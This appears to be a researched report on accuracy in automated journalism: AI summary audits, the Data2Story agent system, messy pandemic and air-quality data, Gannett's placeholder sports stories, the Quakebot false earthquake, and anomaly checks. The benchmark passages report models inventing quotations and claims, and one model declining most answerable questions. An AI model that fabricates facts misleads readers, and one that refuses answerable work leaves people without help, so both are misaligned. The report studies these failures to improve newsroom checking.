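| Song and colleagues | GPT-4.1 wrote texts from 500 data records on five subjects | 0.12 to 1.05 errors per text, depending on the subject |
| Hagar and colleagues | Three tools gave 40 answers about as many as 300 documents | 30% of answers had unsupported content |
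| CJR | Four chatbots summarised local government meetings | Under 1% of facts wrong or invented for the best, GPT-4o |
| Xia and colleagues | Three browsers summarised 13,777 political news articles | Sources contradicted 2.5% of sentences and didn't fully support another 14.7% |

The TikTok test is the closest to investigative reporting. Hagar and colleagues gave each tool 10, 100 or 300 documents and asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about particular testimony. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each included unsupported content in 40% of their answers. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, did so in 13%. The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong. Mostly they overstated what a document showed or guessed at its intended audience, and a few answers contained invented quotations.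 The percentages are only a rough guide, as Hagar and colleagues acknowledge, because the test covered 40 answers on one topic, judged by one person.

The browser audit is far larger. Xia and colleagues collected the summaries in February and March 2026, using features that Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet offer to ordinary readers. A language model, GPT-5.5, then compared each sentence with the article, and its judgements matched a human checker's on 94% of a sample. The researchers conclude that the summaries are "broadly accurate", which is fair if a summary only has to give readers the right idea, but newspapers are held to a higher standard. According to one article, Donald Trump had made few attempts to win over Nikki Haley's supporters. The summary changed this to none, and Trump's staff could reasonably have demanded a correction.

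Earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found worse results, but on a harder task, in which chatbots had to find their own sources and answer questions about the news. A newsroom that supplies the document should expect fewer errors than one that asks an open question.

People make mistakes too, but researchers have studied those less. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) categorizes human errors using corrections printed in newspapers, and notes that little earlier research had looked at such errors directly. Corrections cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so they can't give an error rate to compare with the AI figures. The meeting test is one of the few in which people and models did the same task, and the models did better on short summaries but worse on long ones.

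### How far newer models have improved

Two data-to-text tests used the same records, so their results allow a comparison over time. In 2024, Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek had several small open models write texts from the records and found at least one error in 76% to 86% of them. In 2026, Song and colleagues gave the records to GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, and counted errors per text instead. The share of texts with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per text, so at most 37% of the model's hockey reports and 12% of its general descriptions contained an error. Weather reports were worse, averaging 0.76 errors each, and texts about phones averaged 1.05, which is too high to set a useful limit. Across all five subjects, at most about 56% of the texts contained an error, and fewer did if some contained several.

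The two teams used different judges, which may explain part of the difference. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to count errors, and it ranked the systems much as three human annotators did. The annotators agreed closely on what was incorrect, but much less on what was misleading. Model size also matters less than one might expect. After the extra training described above, a 32-billion-parameter model made only 0.02 errors per hockey report, far fewer than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the best current models probably make fewer errors, but Song and colleagues didn't have any of them write the texts.

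The kind of error is changing too. The small models in *LEMON* wrote text that contradicted a field marked "False". The stronger tools that Hagar and colleagues tested got most names and numbers right but made mistakes about who had said what, and how firmly. These errors are less frequent, but an editor who checks only names, dates and figures will miss them.

### Which items are wrong

An editor can use a low average error rate to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not to locate them. A person checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries for Xia and colleagues, and about 1% of the sentences contained a made-up claim. The nine made-up claims were in nine different summaries, so 10% of the summaries contained one. At that rate, a publisher that put out 400 such summaries a day would publish about 40 with a made-up claim, and somebody would have to compare all 400 with their sources to find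 those 40.

How errors are distributed across summaries matters as much as how many there are. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, 88% against Comet's 83%, but only 25% of its summaries were fully accurate, compared with 42% of Comet's. Edge is therefore better for a reader who wants to trust individual sentences, while a publisher that must correct every faulty item would prefer Comet, because more of its summaries need no correction.

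The evidence that any visible feature marks the risky items is weak. In the browser audit, average accuracy by topic ranged only from 81% for articles on guns to 86% for those on courts. Local News Matters had found its court stories among the riskiest, but it was comparing them with sports and community events, while every article in the audit was political. Length is not a reliable guide either. The long meeting summaries contained more invented material, but in the browser audit longer summaries were slightly more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Errors are also hard to spot from the prose, because models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

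An editor who finds an error in a template system's story can use it to find every other story that used the same rule. But when a language model confuses two witnesses in one article, the editor learns little about whether the next article has errors. A publisher can have a second model look for errors, but that model will also make mistakes.

### Linking each claim to its source

Recording the source of each statement can help when errors have no outward sign, because an editor can then check the statement quickly. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for data journalism. The system starts from a dataset, without instructions about the angle, and produces an illustrated web article.

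The system, also called Data2Story, divides the work among seven language-model agents. A "Detective" searches the web for background. An "Analyst" writes and runs code to calculate the statistics, so the model doesn't estimate them. An "Editor" chooses the findings and outlines the story, a "Designer" produces charts and images, and a "Programmer" builds the page. An "Auditor" then checks the page for broken charts and overlapping elements. Finally, an "Inspector" splits the page into sentences, charts and interactive elements, and links each one to its source, either the line of code that produced a number or the web address of the background information.

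Lin and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets from which people had already made articles. Six came from The Economist, six from The Pudding, a site known for elaborate visual essays, and six from TidyTuesday, a community project for data enthusiasts. The researchers recruited 53 members of the public online, and each read one AI article and the human article on the same data without being told which was which. Readers rated design, storytelling, transparency, use of evidence and insight on a seven-point scale, and the AI articles averaged 4.21 while the human ones averaged 3.38. Thirty-nine readers preferred the AI article, 13 preferred the human one, and one had no preference. The AI articles did better than those from The Economist and TidyTuesday, and as well as those from The Pudding.

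Each pair had about three readers, too few to support conclusions about any single article. The test also measured what lay readers liked, and Lin and colleagues leave a test with professional journalists for later. A bigger problem is that the system could find the human articles on the web. Fourteen of its 18 articles cited the human article they were compared with, and in the Pudding group 44% of its claims cited that article. The researchers accept that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7, may also have seen some of the human articles in training.

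Another company's model could follow and confirm a link for 93% of the claims in the AI articles, by rerunning the code or opening the web page. For the human articles the figure was 25%, but the comparison is uneven because those articles came without full code and the checker had to guess how the journalists had reached their numbers. Lin and colleagues state that these figures measure whether a claim can be traced, not whether it is true. The links could still save an editor time, since the editor could start with the 7% of claims that lack a confirmed one. Two-thirds of the readers found the Inspector helpful, though a quarter found it distracting, mainly because the links were dense and complicated.

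The Inspector can't attach a source to a fact that the article leaves out. About half of the claims in the human articles had no counterpart in the AI versions. One Economist article compared football managers with star players and showed that the players matter far more, but Data2Story charted only the managers. A reporter who covered repair cafés, where volunteers mend broken goods, had learned from experts that manufacturers make some products hard to repair. Data2Story could rank which objects people managed to fix, but the table didn't include the reasons. Lin and colleagues point out that the system can't call a source or ask a company for its response. It also runs without human feedback, and they don't rule out invented claims.

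A link to a source also doesn't guarantee that the source is correct. If the dataset contains a wrong figure, the code will run without an error, the checker will get the same answer, and the Inspector will attach a valid source to a false statement.

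## Incomplete, late and inconsistent data

Most newsrooms that automate stories depend on data from other organizations. A league or a health authority decides which fields to fill, when to publish them and whether to rearrange the table, usually without considering automated news. As a result, the data are often incomplete, late, inconsistent, ambiguous or changing in format. These problems can arise without anyone making a mistake, whereas a false record that is complete and looks normal usually starts with one.

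During the COVID-19 pandemic, newsrooms met all of these problems at once. Samuel Danzon-Chambaud, who researches automated journalism, interviewed people at nine news organisations between July and December 2020 for CJR's *Covering COVID-19 with automated news* (2021). The organisations included The Times in London, the Bavarian public broadcaster BR, the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and the news agencies of Norway and Canada. Seven of the nine had already automated other kinds of story. The interviewees spent much of their time dealing with problems in the data, although the pandemic had seemed an ideal subject for automation because authorities published numbers every day and each day's story resembled the last.

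For his study, Danzon-Chambaud chose organisations that had got automation working and relied on what they told him. He didn't count how many false stories went out, so the interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

### What an empty field can mean

A program can't handle a missing value correctly without knowing why the field is empty. *News bot for the newsroom* (Dierickx, 2017) lists four possible meanings of a missing value, taken from a database textbook. All four could occur in the record of Northbridge's invented 3–2 win.

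| Empty field | What the gap means |
|---|---|
| Attendance | The figure exists, but the club hasn't sent it |
| Penalty shoot-out score | The field doesn't apply, because a league match can't have a shoot-out |
| Player sent off | The field applies to any match, but the referee sent nobody off |
| Yellow cards | The value is zero |

The program can't distinguish between the four gaps. If it treats every gap as zero, it gets the yellow cards right but may report that attendance was zero. If it skips every gap, it avoids that mistake but can't report that there were no yellow cards. The developers need a separate rule for each field, and to write it they need to know how the people who fill in the record use that field.

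Laurence Dierickx, a researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, built Bxl'air, a bot that began collecting air-quality measurements in April 2017 for Alter Échos, a small Belgian newsroom. It tracked five pollutants, published a daily bulletin and sent e-mail alerts when a value exceeded a World Health Organization (WHO) limit. Some cells in the source tables contained only "NA", so she had the program print "Data not available" where necessary.

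Suppose two stations measure 48 and 45 units of a pollutant, the reading from a third is "NA", and the limit is 40. If the program leaves out the third station, the average is 46.5, which is above the limit. If it counts "NA" as zero, the average is 31, and a bulletin would report that the air was within the limit. Leaving the station out is better, but it can still mislead if the missing station is usually the cleanest or the dirtiest of the three.

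Gaps in the data may also be temporary. Dierickx (2020), in *The Social Construction of News Automation and the User Experience*, reports that the Brussels agency sometimes filled in missing values a few days later and corrected abnormal ones. A bulletin could therefore match its source when published but differ from it days later.

### How a weekend backlog becomes a surge

When data arrive late, the program can receive a real number for the wrong day. The managing editor of the news service Omni told Danzon-Chambaud that hospital statistics offices in Sweden closed at weekends, so the death count jumped at the start of the week. The journalists were misled at first too, and she recalled thinking "Wow, that's so many deaths in 24 hours" before they realised that the figure covered perhaps the past week. An editor at the British agency RADAR described a similar delay, in which one day's figures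 included deaths from a week earlier.

In a hypothetical week, exactly 20 people die every day. On Saturday and Sunday, only five of each day's deaths reach the official count, and Monday's count includes the other 30. Every earlier week followed the same pattern.

| Day | Deaths that day | Deaths reported | Change from previous day | Seven-day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
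| Thursday | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Friday | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Saturday | 20 | 5 | −15 | 20 |
| Sunday | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Monday | 20 | 50 | +45 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 20 | −30 | 20 |

A template that compares each count with the previous one would report a 75% fall on Saturday and a tenfold rise on Monday. Both calculations are correct, but the number of people dying hasn't changed. The seven-day average is the sum of the last seven counts divided by seven. Any seven consecutive days include one Saturday, one Sunday and one Monday, so the total is always 140 and the average is always 20.

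The average works less well when the delay changes. Suppose the next Monday is a public holiday, so only five deaths reach the count that day and the rest appear on Tuesday. The average drops by about a third on the holiday, to 13.6, and returns to 20 on Tuesday, when the count is 65. But the following Monday it jumps to 26.4, because the seven days now include both that Tuesday's backlog and the new Monday's. A program would report a false decline and, a week later, a false surge.

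Averages are also slow to show a real change. If the true number of deaths doubled to 40 on a Wednesday, that day's average would only reach about 23. Sorting deaths by the day they occurred removes the false Monday surge, but the latest days always look low until the late reports arrive. A template that doesn't correct for this could report a false decline every morning.

A newsroom also needs past figures to calculate an average. The Finnish health institute published only the current day's numbers, so Helsingin Sanomat's data team had to save each day's figures. Its data journalist pointed out that comparing one week with the previous one takes two weeks of saved figures. At Omni, the system sometimes picked up figures from a health authority's data feed before the authority had announced them, which raised the question of whether they were public yet.

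### The same word for different counts

In Switzerland, some cantons' COVID-19 death counts included people in elderly care who had probably died of the disease, while the Federal Office of Public Health counted only laboratory-confirmed deaths. The publisher Tamedia had to choose between the two counts. Its project lead told Danzon-Chambaud that neither was right or wrong, but that a newsroom had to be very open about which it used.

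That is good advice for a single article, but it doesn't make the two counts comparable. Suppose a canton reports 50 deaths, 12 of them unconfirmed, and the federal office reports 38 for the same canton. A program that used the canton's figure yesterday and the federal one today would write that the total had fallen by 12. If it ranked the cantons, those that count unconfirmed deaths would look worse off. Readers can't tell from the sentence "50 people have died" whether unconfirmed deaths are included.

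Other countries had similar problems. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each published data in a different way, which made it harder for The Times to compare their figures. A manager at the Norwegian agency NTB said that the country's 356 municipalities had "356 different ways of sharing the data". Canadian provinces published at different times of day, so a national total could combine today's figure from one province with yesterday's from another.

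Even within a single source, a label can mislead. BR's technical lead gave the example of intensive care beds. If a table lists 40 free beds, a program will write that 40 beds are available. Most readers will take this to mean that the hospitals can admit 40 more patients, but some hospitals with free beds didn't have enough trained staff for them. "Cases" was ambiguous too, because the count left out many people with mild or no symptoms. BR's journalists debated which of these figures to report. A template can include an explanation of a term if someone recognizes that readers need it.

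### When the table changes

A program that reads a web page typically looks for a number in a fixed place, such as the third column. If the publisher moves the columns, the program may read the wrong number. The Finnish health institute published its afternoon figures in a web table whose structure kept changing. At one point the number of hospital patients moved to another column. The changes seemed to come at the end of the week, and Helsingin Sanomat's team worked late on Fridays to prevent trouble over the weekend. The data journalist at The Times said, presumably exaggerating, that the structure of Public Health England's data seemed to change every half an hour, and he called it "really difficult to rely on them as a source".

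Some format errors stop the program. At Canadian Press, reporters typed their provinces' numbers into a shared spreadsheet, and sometimes someone pasted in something that wasn't a number or added a comma. The calculations then failed, and the developer found out immediately. A moved column is more dangerous because the program still reads a valid number. If 310 people are in hospital and 4,200 took a test, a program reading the wrong column will report that 4,200 are in hospital, and nothing in the sentence will look wrong.

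### Dierickx's tests, and why projects still fail

Developers can check for many of these weaknesses before they write any templates. Dierickx proposes three groups of tests. The first group consists of formal tests with yes-or-no answers, such as whether each record has a unique identifier, whether dates follow a standard and whether any values are missing. The second covers what a journalist needs, such as a primary source, enough data and a date for the last update. The third is an overall judgement of the source, access to the data, and the data's documentation, suitability for automation and news value.

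The tests ruled out one of two public sources of air quality data for Brussels. The regional environment agency's data were too incomplete, so Dierickx used those of IRCEL-CELINE, the agency that serves all three Belgian regions. Its tables were clear but had no Brussels average for nitrogen dioxide, so she had the program calculate one. The agency also considered one station unrepresentative of the city's nitrogen dioxide pollution. That station had some of the highest readings, and Dierickx decided that a journalistic project should include it. The agency may have had a sound statistical reason for its view, but if the program had excluded the station without flagging it, the story would have omitted some of the worst pollution.

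The published documentation didn't explain how the agency collected and validated its data, so Dierickx had to interview its staff. Such interviews are easy to skip, but yes-or-no tests can't replace them. The tests also assess a dataset only on the day somebody applies them, so the Finnish table could have passed on Thursday and failed on Friday. Dierickx therefore also wanted regular monitoring of the bot's sources.

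Dierickx, Lindén and colleagues (2023) present a later version of the framework in *AI in the newsroom*. It replaces a yes-or-no question about missing values with questions about what proportion is missing and why. They tried it on datasets for automated fact-checking and found empty values, no licence and no mention of the last update. They accept that it doesn't work for the most complex AI systems, because the origin of most of their data is uncertain.

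Even with good data, an automated news tool may go unused. Dierickx (2019) argued that bad data can cause an automation project to fail, but that human and social factors remain essential. Dierickx (2020) reported that, of the six journalists for whom she built Bxl'air bot, two were closely involved in the design and only one used its data in an article. Some of the others said numbers scared them. The bot also needed continual human upkeep, which the journalists didn't notice. One of the two who had helped design it praised its data as "reliable, scientific".

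The second project, Quotebot, was meant to draft stock market reports for the Belgian newspaper L'Echo. The paper's journalists were enthusiastic and expected it to save each of them half an hour a day. But L'Echo's contract with its data supplier turned out not to cover real-time figures for every market, so the paper revised the contract and adjusted what it asked of the program. The writing was a bigger obstacle. The outside developer knew little about stock markets, and after five rounds of corrections a journalist complained so angrily about the workload that the project stopped for months. Another journalist judged the articles "neither reliable nor usable". Bad data were not the main reason why journalists in either newsroom didn't use the program. Two Belgian projects are a small sample, but they suggest that automation shouldn't be treated as purely a data problem.

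### Sports results from coaches and fans

Sport is probably one of the safest subjects for automation in the top leagues, because companies sell accurate data about them. Nobody pays for such data in the lower divisions. In March 2015, AP announced automated stories about lower-division college sport, which it had not covered before. According to the Tow Center chapter, AP's Lou Ferrara found the project harder than expected. Coaches often entered the statistics themselves and nobody checked them strictly, so the data could be messy and contain errors. AP's automated stories about company earnings, which used data from the specialist firm Zacks Investment Research, had caused less trouble.

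In August 2023, the American newspaper group Gannett published automated reports on high school matches, written by a template system called Lede AI. One report in the Columbus Dispatch had unfilled placeholders in its opening sentence, which said that "the Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT" had beaten "the Westerville North LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT". Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reproduces the sentence, and KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* adds that the Internet Archive kept a copy of the page. Gannett paused the project but didn't answer Axios's question about whether its newsrooms had reviewed the reports before publication.

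Jay Allred, a co-founder of Lede AI, said in On the Media's radio interview *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that bugs in the special code his company had written for Gannett put a variable where the mascot's name should have been. Readers could easily assume instead that the team names were missing from the data. Some reports also had two opening paragraphs with the same facts. Nobody outside the company has examined the code, but Allred had little to gain by blaming his own staff.

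The reports were also based on little more than the scores. Lede AI took these from ScoreStream, a service that often gets them from fans at the match. Allred called the data "very accurate" but gave no figures. The program used the scores to choose a template suited to a close or one-sided match. Readers complained that a football report named no players, and Allred said readers often asked for names and longer stories.

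The placeholders embarrassed Gannett because everybody could see them. If the code had left each missing name blank, the sentence would have read "The Worthington Christian defeated the Westerville North 2-1". That is awkward, but few people would have shared it online, and the fault might have lasted all season.

### Places and topics that drop out

Incomplete data also affect which stories get written. In Finland's 2017 elections, the Valtteri program could write about the small municipality of Padasjoki because the results had a row for every municipality. Pandemic data were much less uniform. Before Finland had a central data feed, reporters at Helsingin Sanomat had to check the websites of 21 health areas by hand. Omni's managing editor regretted that the automated local updates had come too late, when single cases were no longer breaking news.

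A Norwegian developer facing 356 layouts would sensibly start with the largest municipalities, since each layout takes similar effort but Oslo has far more readers than a fishing village. The village then gets no automated story. It most likely has fewer reporters too, so the places automation could help most are also the hardest for it to cover.

School sport has the same problem. Allred's own news site, Richland Source in Ohio, has ten staff, including one full-time sports reporter, and its region has well over 20 high schools. On a typical evening, its reporters cover the three biggest games and the program writes up three more. But the program can report on a match only if somebody records the score, which is less likely when a team has few supporters at the ground.

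Missing rows also distort the stories that do appear. If six of a county's 20 municipalities haven't reported when the program runs, it produces 14 local stories and a summary of the county. If the worst-affected municipality is among the missing six, the summary will wrongly name the second-worst as having the highest infection rate in the county, even though the program ranked the rows it had correctly.

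Sometimes nobody has collected the data. The European Commission complained that Brussels wasn't measuring nitrogen dioxide where its concentrations were highest, and no program can supply the missing measurements. Bxl'air bot also measured black carbon, a type of fine particle that may be more harmful than others. But the bot's e-mail alerts depended on WHO limits, and the WHO had set none for black carbon, so even a very high reading couldn't set off an alert.

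### What language models do with gaps

Language models could help a lot with some of these problems. To collect figures from 356 municipal websites with traditional software, a developer would have to write separate rules for many of the sites and fix those rules whenever a page changed. A language model can often find the right number in an unfamiliar layout, but it is much less certain to handle a missing number well.

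*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the British news agency of the same name, tested how well language models handle different faults in data tables. The researchers damaged up to 10% of the rows in clean tables, for instance by deleting values, mixing units or making two columns contradict each other. The models could write and run code, and were warned in their instructions about every type of fault. OpenAI's o4-mini answered all the questions correctly with clean tables, but only 79% when formats were inconsistent, 51% when values were missing and 41% when fields contradicted each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower with clean tables, at 85%, but higher when values were missing, at 74%.

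These percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for current newsrooms, because both models are well over a year old and the test's designers looked for problems that models found hard. The way the models failed is more informative, because with code available they tended to apply a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. That is sometimes the correct solution, but in other cases the missing value could be calculated from other columns, and deleting the row gave a wrong answer.

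More recent models still struggle with large, untidy files. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, gave 20 model configurations 70 requests from professionals about real or realistic spreadsheets. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts. The test was harsh, because each request had about 11 requirements and the professionals had started from tasks on which AI had failed them. Some of the traps would be familiar to a data journalist, including a total that left out a row and a filter that hid a relevant record. One request asked for the codes on medical forms that would identify patients who were housebound or had arthritis. A complete answer had to mention that the baseline form had no field for arthritis, which the model failed to do in the attempt that Garre and colleagues analysed.

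Models can recognise a gap in the data when the question makes it obvious that they can report one. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on satellite images and accepted "insufficient evidence" as an answer to any question. Where that was the right answer, ten models gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Some models were too cautious. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer 58.5% of the time on a group of answerable questions that needed a map, though 98% of the answers it gave were right. A newsroom might accept this if it had enough staff to handle whatever the model declined.

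Partial information seems to be harder for models to handle than missing information. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on pages that either omitted the answer or gave only a broader category, such as the general type of a disease. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer 84% of the time when the page omitted the answer, but only 55% when it gave the category. The other two main models showed a similar drop. Much fuzzy data also gives only the broader category. For example, a police notice may say that a man is in custody without giving the charge, and a model could fill in a typical one.

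A related mistake is to treat "not in the list" as "didn't happen". Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Absence Is Evidence* that a list supports a "no" only if it is complete and covers everything in the question. A full list of men's matches, for example, can't show that the women's team didn't play. They tested mostly small models from three families and found that these often treated partial lists as complete. Changing the instructions didn't reliably solve this, because a model that became more careful with partial lists could also start answering "unknown" when the list was complete. Larger models may do better, but a newsroom that uses a cheap model for thousands of short items should test whether it can tell partial lists from complete ones.

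Fluent writing makes all these faults harder to notice. A language model with no name for the Worthington Christian team would probably rephrase the sentence to avoid the name, or supply a plausible one, rather than print a placeholder. If it received only the invented figures for Sunday and Monday, five deaths and then 50, it might add a line about hospitals under growing pressure, much as a model in the previous section added exhaustion to an airport worker's shift. If it deleted the six municipalities that hadn't reported, it could still write a polished article about infection rates across the county, and an editor would have to compare the article with the original table to discover the omission.

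## False records that look normal, and automatic checks on them

A record can have a plausible value in every field and still be false. In the invented example of Northbridge's 3–2 win, suppose the person recording the match mistakenly credits Moreno's winning goal to Hale. The goals still add up to 3–2, but Hale now has three, so the program reports a hat-trick that never happened. A rule for missing values would not catch the error, because every field is filled in.

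The best-known case involves Quakebot, a Los Angeles Times program that fills a template with data from US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake alerts. On 21 June 2017 the paper reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, slightly larger than the Northridge earthquake that devastated parts of Los Angeles in 1994. The earthquake it reported had happened in 1925.

### How a 1925 earthquake became news in 2017

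The Washington Post's *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017) and the Los Angeles Times's explanation, which the media ethics site iMediaEthics quotes, describe the sequence of events.

1. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the location of the 1925 earthquake in the USGS's records. Scientists had worked out that the recorded position was six miles off.
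2. The USGS web pages took the correction properly, but in the email system the year changed from 1925 to 2025. The software treated the old earthquake as a new one and emailed subscribers at about 4:51 p.m.
3. Quakebot wrote its story from the email. The paper's website carried it at 4:52, and an automated tweet went out too.
4. At 4:55 the paper updated the article to explain that the report was wrong. It also deleted the tweet.
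5. The USGS announced the false alarm on Twitter soon after the alert and put a fuller statement on its website within half an hour. Its correction by email took about an hour.

The date in the alert was 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. The BBC article *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that few other news organisations reacted directly to the alert, because of that date. The email also linked to a USGS page with the correct year, as Sheppard (2017) pointed out in *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara* for the local television station ABC7. Checking either the date in the alert or the linked page would therefore have stopped the story.

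It is unclear whether an editor saw the story before it was published. A spokesperson for the paper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication. The Washington Post reported that the paper published this one automatically. Both accounts could be true if an editor approved the story within the minute, but that would have left little time to read the date.

Accounts also differ on how long the false story stayed up. An early Associated Press report in the Star-Advertiser, *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*, says the Los Angeles Times retracted it after 20 minutes, while LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* says the paper did so almost immediately. The best evidence is probably the paper's own update log, which records the first correction three minutes after publication. The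 20 minutes may refer to the tweet.

The spokesperson also described Quakebot posts as "single-source", relying on the USGS. That was reasonable, because the USGS knows far more about earthquakes than any newspaper, and Quakebot had covered hundreds of them since 2014 without a known error of this size. But a program with one source repeats that source's errors.

### Limits, dates and past values

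An anomaly check is an automatic test that flags or holds back an item whose data look implausible. The simplest is a range limit, where developers set the lowest and highest values allowed in a field, for example to reject a negative attendance or a 104% vote share. A range limit would have stopped Quakebot's false story only if it rejected magnitude 6.8. An earthquake of that size had really happened there, so the same limit would have blocked a true report of another one.

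Range limits catch impossible or nearly impossible values. On 16 October 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency warned a large part of the country about an earthquake that its system had put at magnitude 9.9. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The largest earthquake ever measured, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). An automated news program that held back anything above 9.5 would have caught this warning, but not the false magnitude 9.1 alert for Tokyo that the same agency sent in August 2016.

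A date check compares the time of the event with the time the record arrives. A rule for Quakebot might accept only earthquakes from the past hour. It would have rejected this alert, which was dated 2,930 days ahead, and would also have rejected it if the year had stayed 1925. The check takes one line of code, but developers have to compare times in the same time zone. Many feeds use UTC, the international standard, which is seven hours ahead of California in summer. A program that compared UTC with the local clock would treat every genuine earthquake as a future one and publish nothing. A date check would also have missed the error if the faulty software had given the old earthquake the current date.

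Automatic checks can also compare fields with each other. In the Japanese case, the system calculated the magnitude using a location far out in the Pacific, then forecast the shaking from an earthquake of that magnitude in the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan. The two locations should have been identical, and checking that they matched would have exposed the fault even if the calculated magnitude had been a believable 8.

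The most flexible check measures how far a new value lies from past ones:

distance = |new value − median of past values| ÷ interquartile range

Suppose a bot's last 100 earthquakes had a median magnitude of 3.3, and the middle half ran from 3.1 to 3.6, an interquartile range of 0.5. A magnitude of 3.5 is 0.2 above the median, so its distance is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The false 6.8 is 3.5 above the median, so its distance is 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7, and a program that held every report with a distance above 4 would have held it.

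Many programs use the mean and standard deviation instead, which can fail badly on short series because one wild value inflates the standard deviation and so looks less unusual. In a set of ten figures that includes the suspect one, no figure can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that holds only figures beyond that limit would never hold any.

None of these tests would detect a small error that looks ordinary. The Associated Press article *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* explains that a large earthquake often sets off false reports of minor ones in distant parts of the world, and that the USGS usually retracts them quickly. These "ghost" earthquakes have the right date, a plausible place and a typical magnitude, so only a second source or the retraction would reveal them.

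The following table shows the result of each check on four false alerts. The results assume a magnitude limit of 9.5. For the past-value check, they also assume the bot's invented history and a limit of 4. The Nevada alert, from December 2025, reported an earthquake that never happened.

| False alert | Range limit | Date check | Past values | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 6.8 (2017) | Passes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
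| Typical ghost earthquake, 3.4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stops it, perhaps slowly |
| Nevada, 5.9 (2025) | Passes | Passes | Stops it | Stops it |
| Japan, 9.9 (2026) | Stops it | Passes | Stops it | Stops it |

The past-value column looks better than it should, because the same check would also stop every true earthquake above magnitude 5.3.

### False alarms and missed errors

Raising the limit on a past-value check lets more false records through, while lowering it holds back more correct ones. In this invented example, a publisher receives 10,000 records a year, 20 of them false. The program holds every record whose distance from past values is above the limit, and a person spends five minutes checking each held record.

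| Limit | True records held | False records held | False records published | Checking time a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 4 | 60 | 11 | 9 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 400 | 16 | 4 | 35 hours |

Lowering the limit from 4 to 2 stops five more false stories. It also delays another 340 true ones, 68 for each extra error caught, and takes about 29 more hours of work. That is probably not worthwhile for football results, but the extra hours are justified if the stories name people accused of crimes.

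Four false records get through even at the lowest limit because their values are close to normal. Lowering the limit further would eventually catch them, but it would also hold up a large share of everything the publisher receives, which would remove much of the speed that made automation attractive.

### Why the biggest news looks like a mistake

The table counts all true records equally, although some matter more as news. The eight true records that the program holds even at a limit of 6 are the most extreme of the year and probably include its biggest stories. With the same invented history as before, the real Northridge earthquake, at magnitude 6.7, has a distance of 6.8 and the false Santa Barbara one has a distance of 7, so no sensible limit separates them.

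Valtteri, the Finnish election program, used almost the same fraction to find news and put the most unusual figures at the top of the story. An anomaly check holds such figures back. Both uses make sense, since an unusual figure is more likely than an ordinary one to be important and more likely to be wrong.

An alert for a large earthquake is more likely to be false than one for a small earthquake because large earthquakes are much rarer. Suppose a region has 98 true alerts and two false ones for small earthquakes each year, so 2% of the small alerts are false. If it has one true alert and one false one for large earthquakes every 25 years, half the large alerts are false, even though false large alerts are 50 times rarer than false small ones.

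Let p be the chance that an alert is false, F the harm of publishing a false story and D the harm of delaying a true one. Holding the story is worthwhile if

p × F > (1 − p) × D

To justify holding an alert, F must be more than 49 times D for the small earthquakes, where p is 0.02, but only greater than D for the large ones, where p is 0.5. This seems to favour holding large alerts, but D is also greatest when an earthquake has just hit a city. A filter that discards extreme values would block the story readers most want. It is better for the program to hold the story briefly and look for confirmation, or to publish one sentence saying that the USGS has sent an automatic alert that is not yet confirmed.

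Systems can also withhold warnings by accident. In October 2026, customers of the Japanese phone company NTT Docomo didn't receive the magnitude 9.9 warning. The company told the government that its system had failed to process data whose format had partly changed, according to *ドコモ端末に緊急地震速報が届かず 総務相「他社にも必要な対応を促す」* (春夏冬, 2026). This fault, rather than a filter for absurd values, stopped the false alarm, and it would also have stopped a real warning.

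In finance, an extreme figure may reflect a real disaster, a typing error, or a correct price that can't be compared directly with earlier ones, as when a stock split made Netflix's shares appear to have crashed.

### What counts as a second source

A second source is useful only if it doesn't share the fault of the first. After the Santa Barbara alert, automated accounts sent dozens of tweets about the earthquake, according to the Associated Press. A program that checked the alert by counting tweets would have found plenty, all repeating the same email. There were no posts from people who had felt shaking, though such posts usually appear in large numbers before the official alert.

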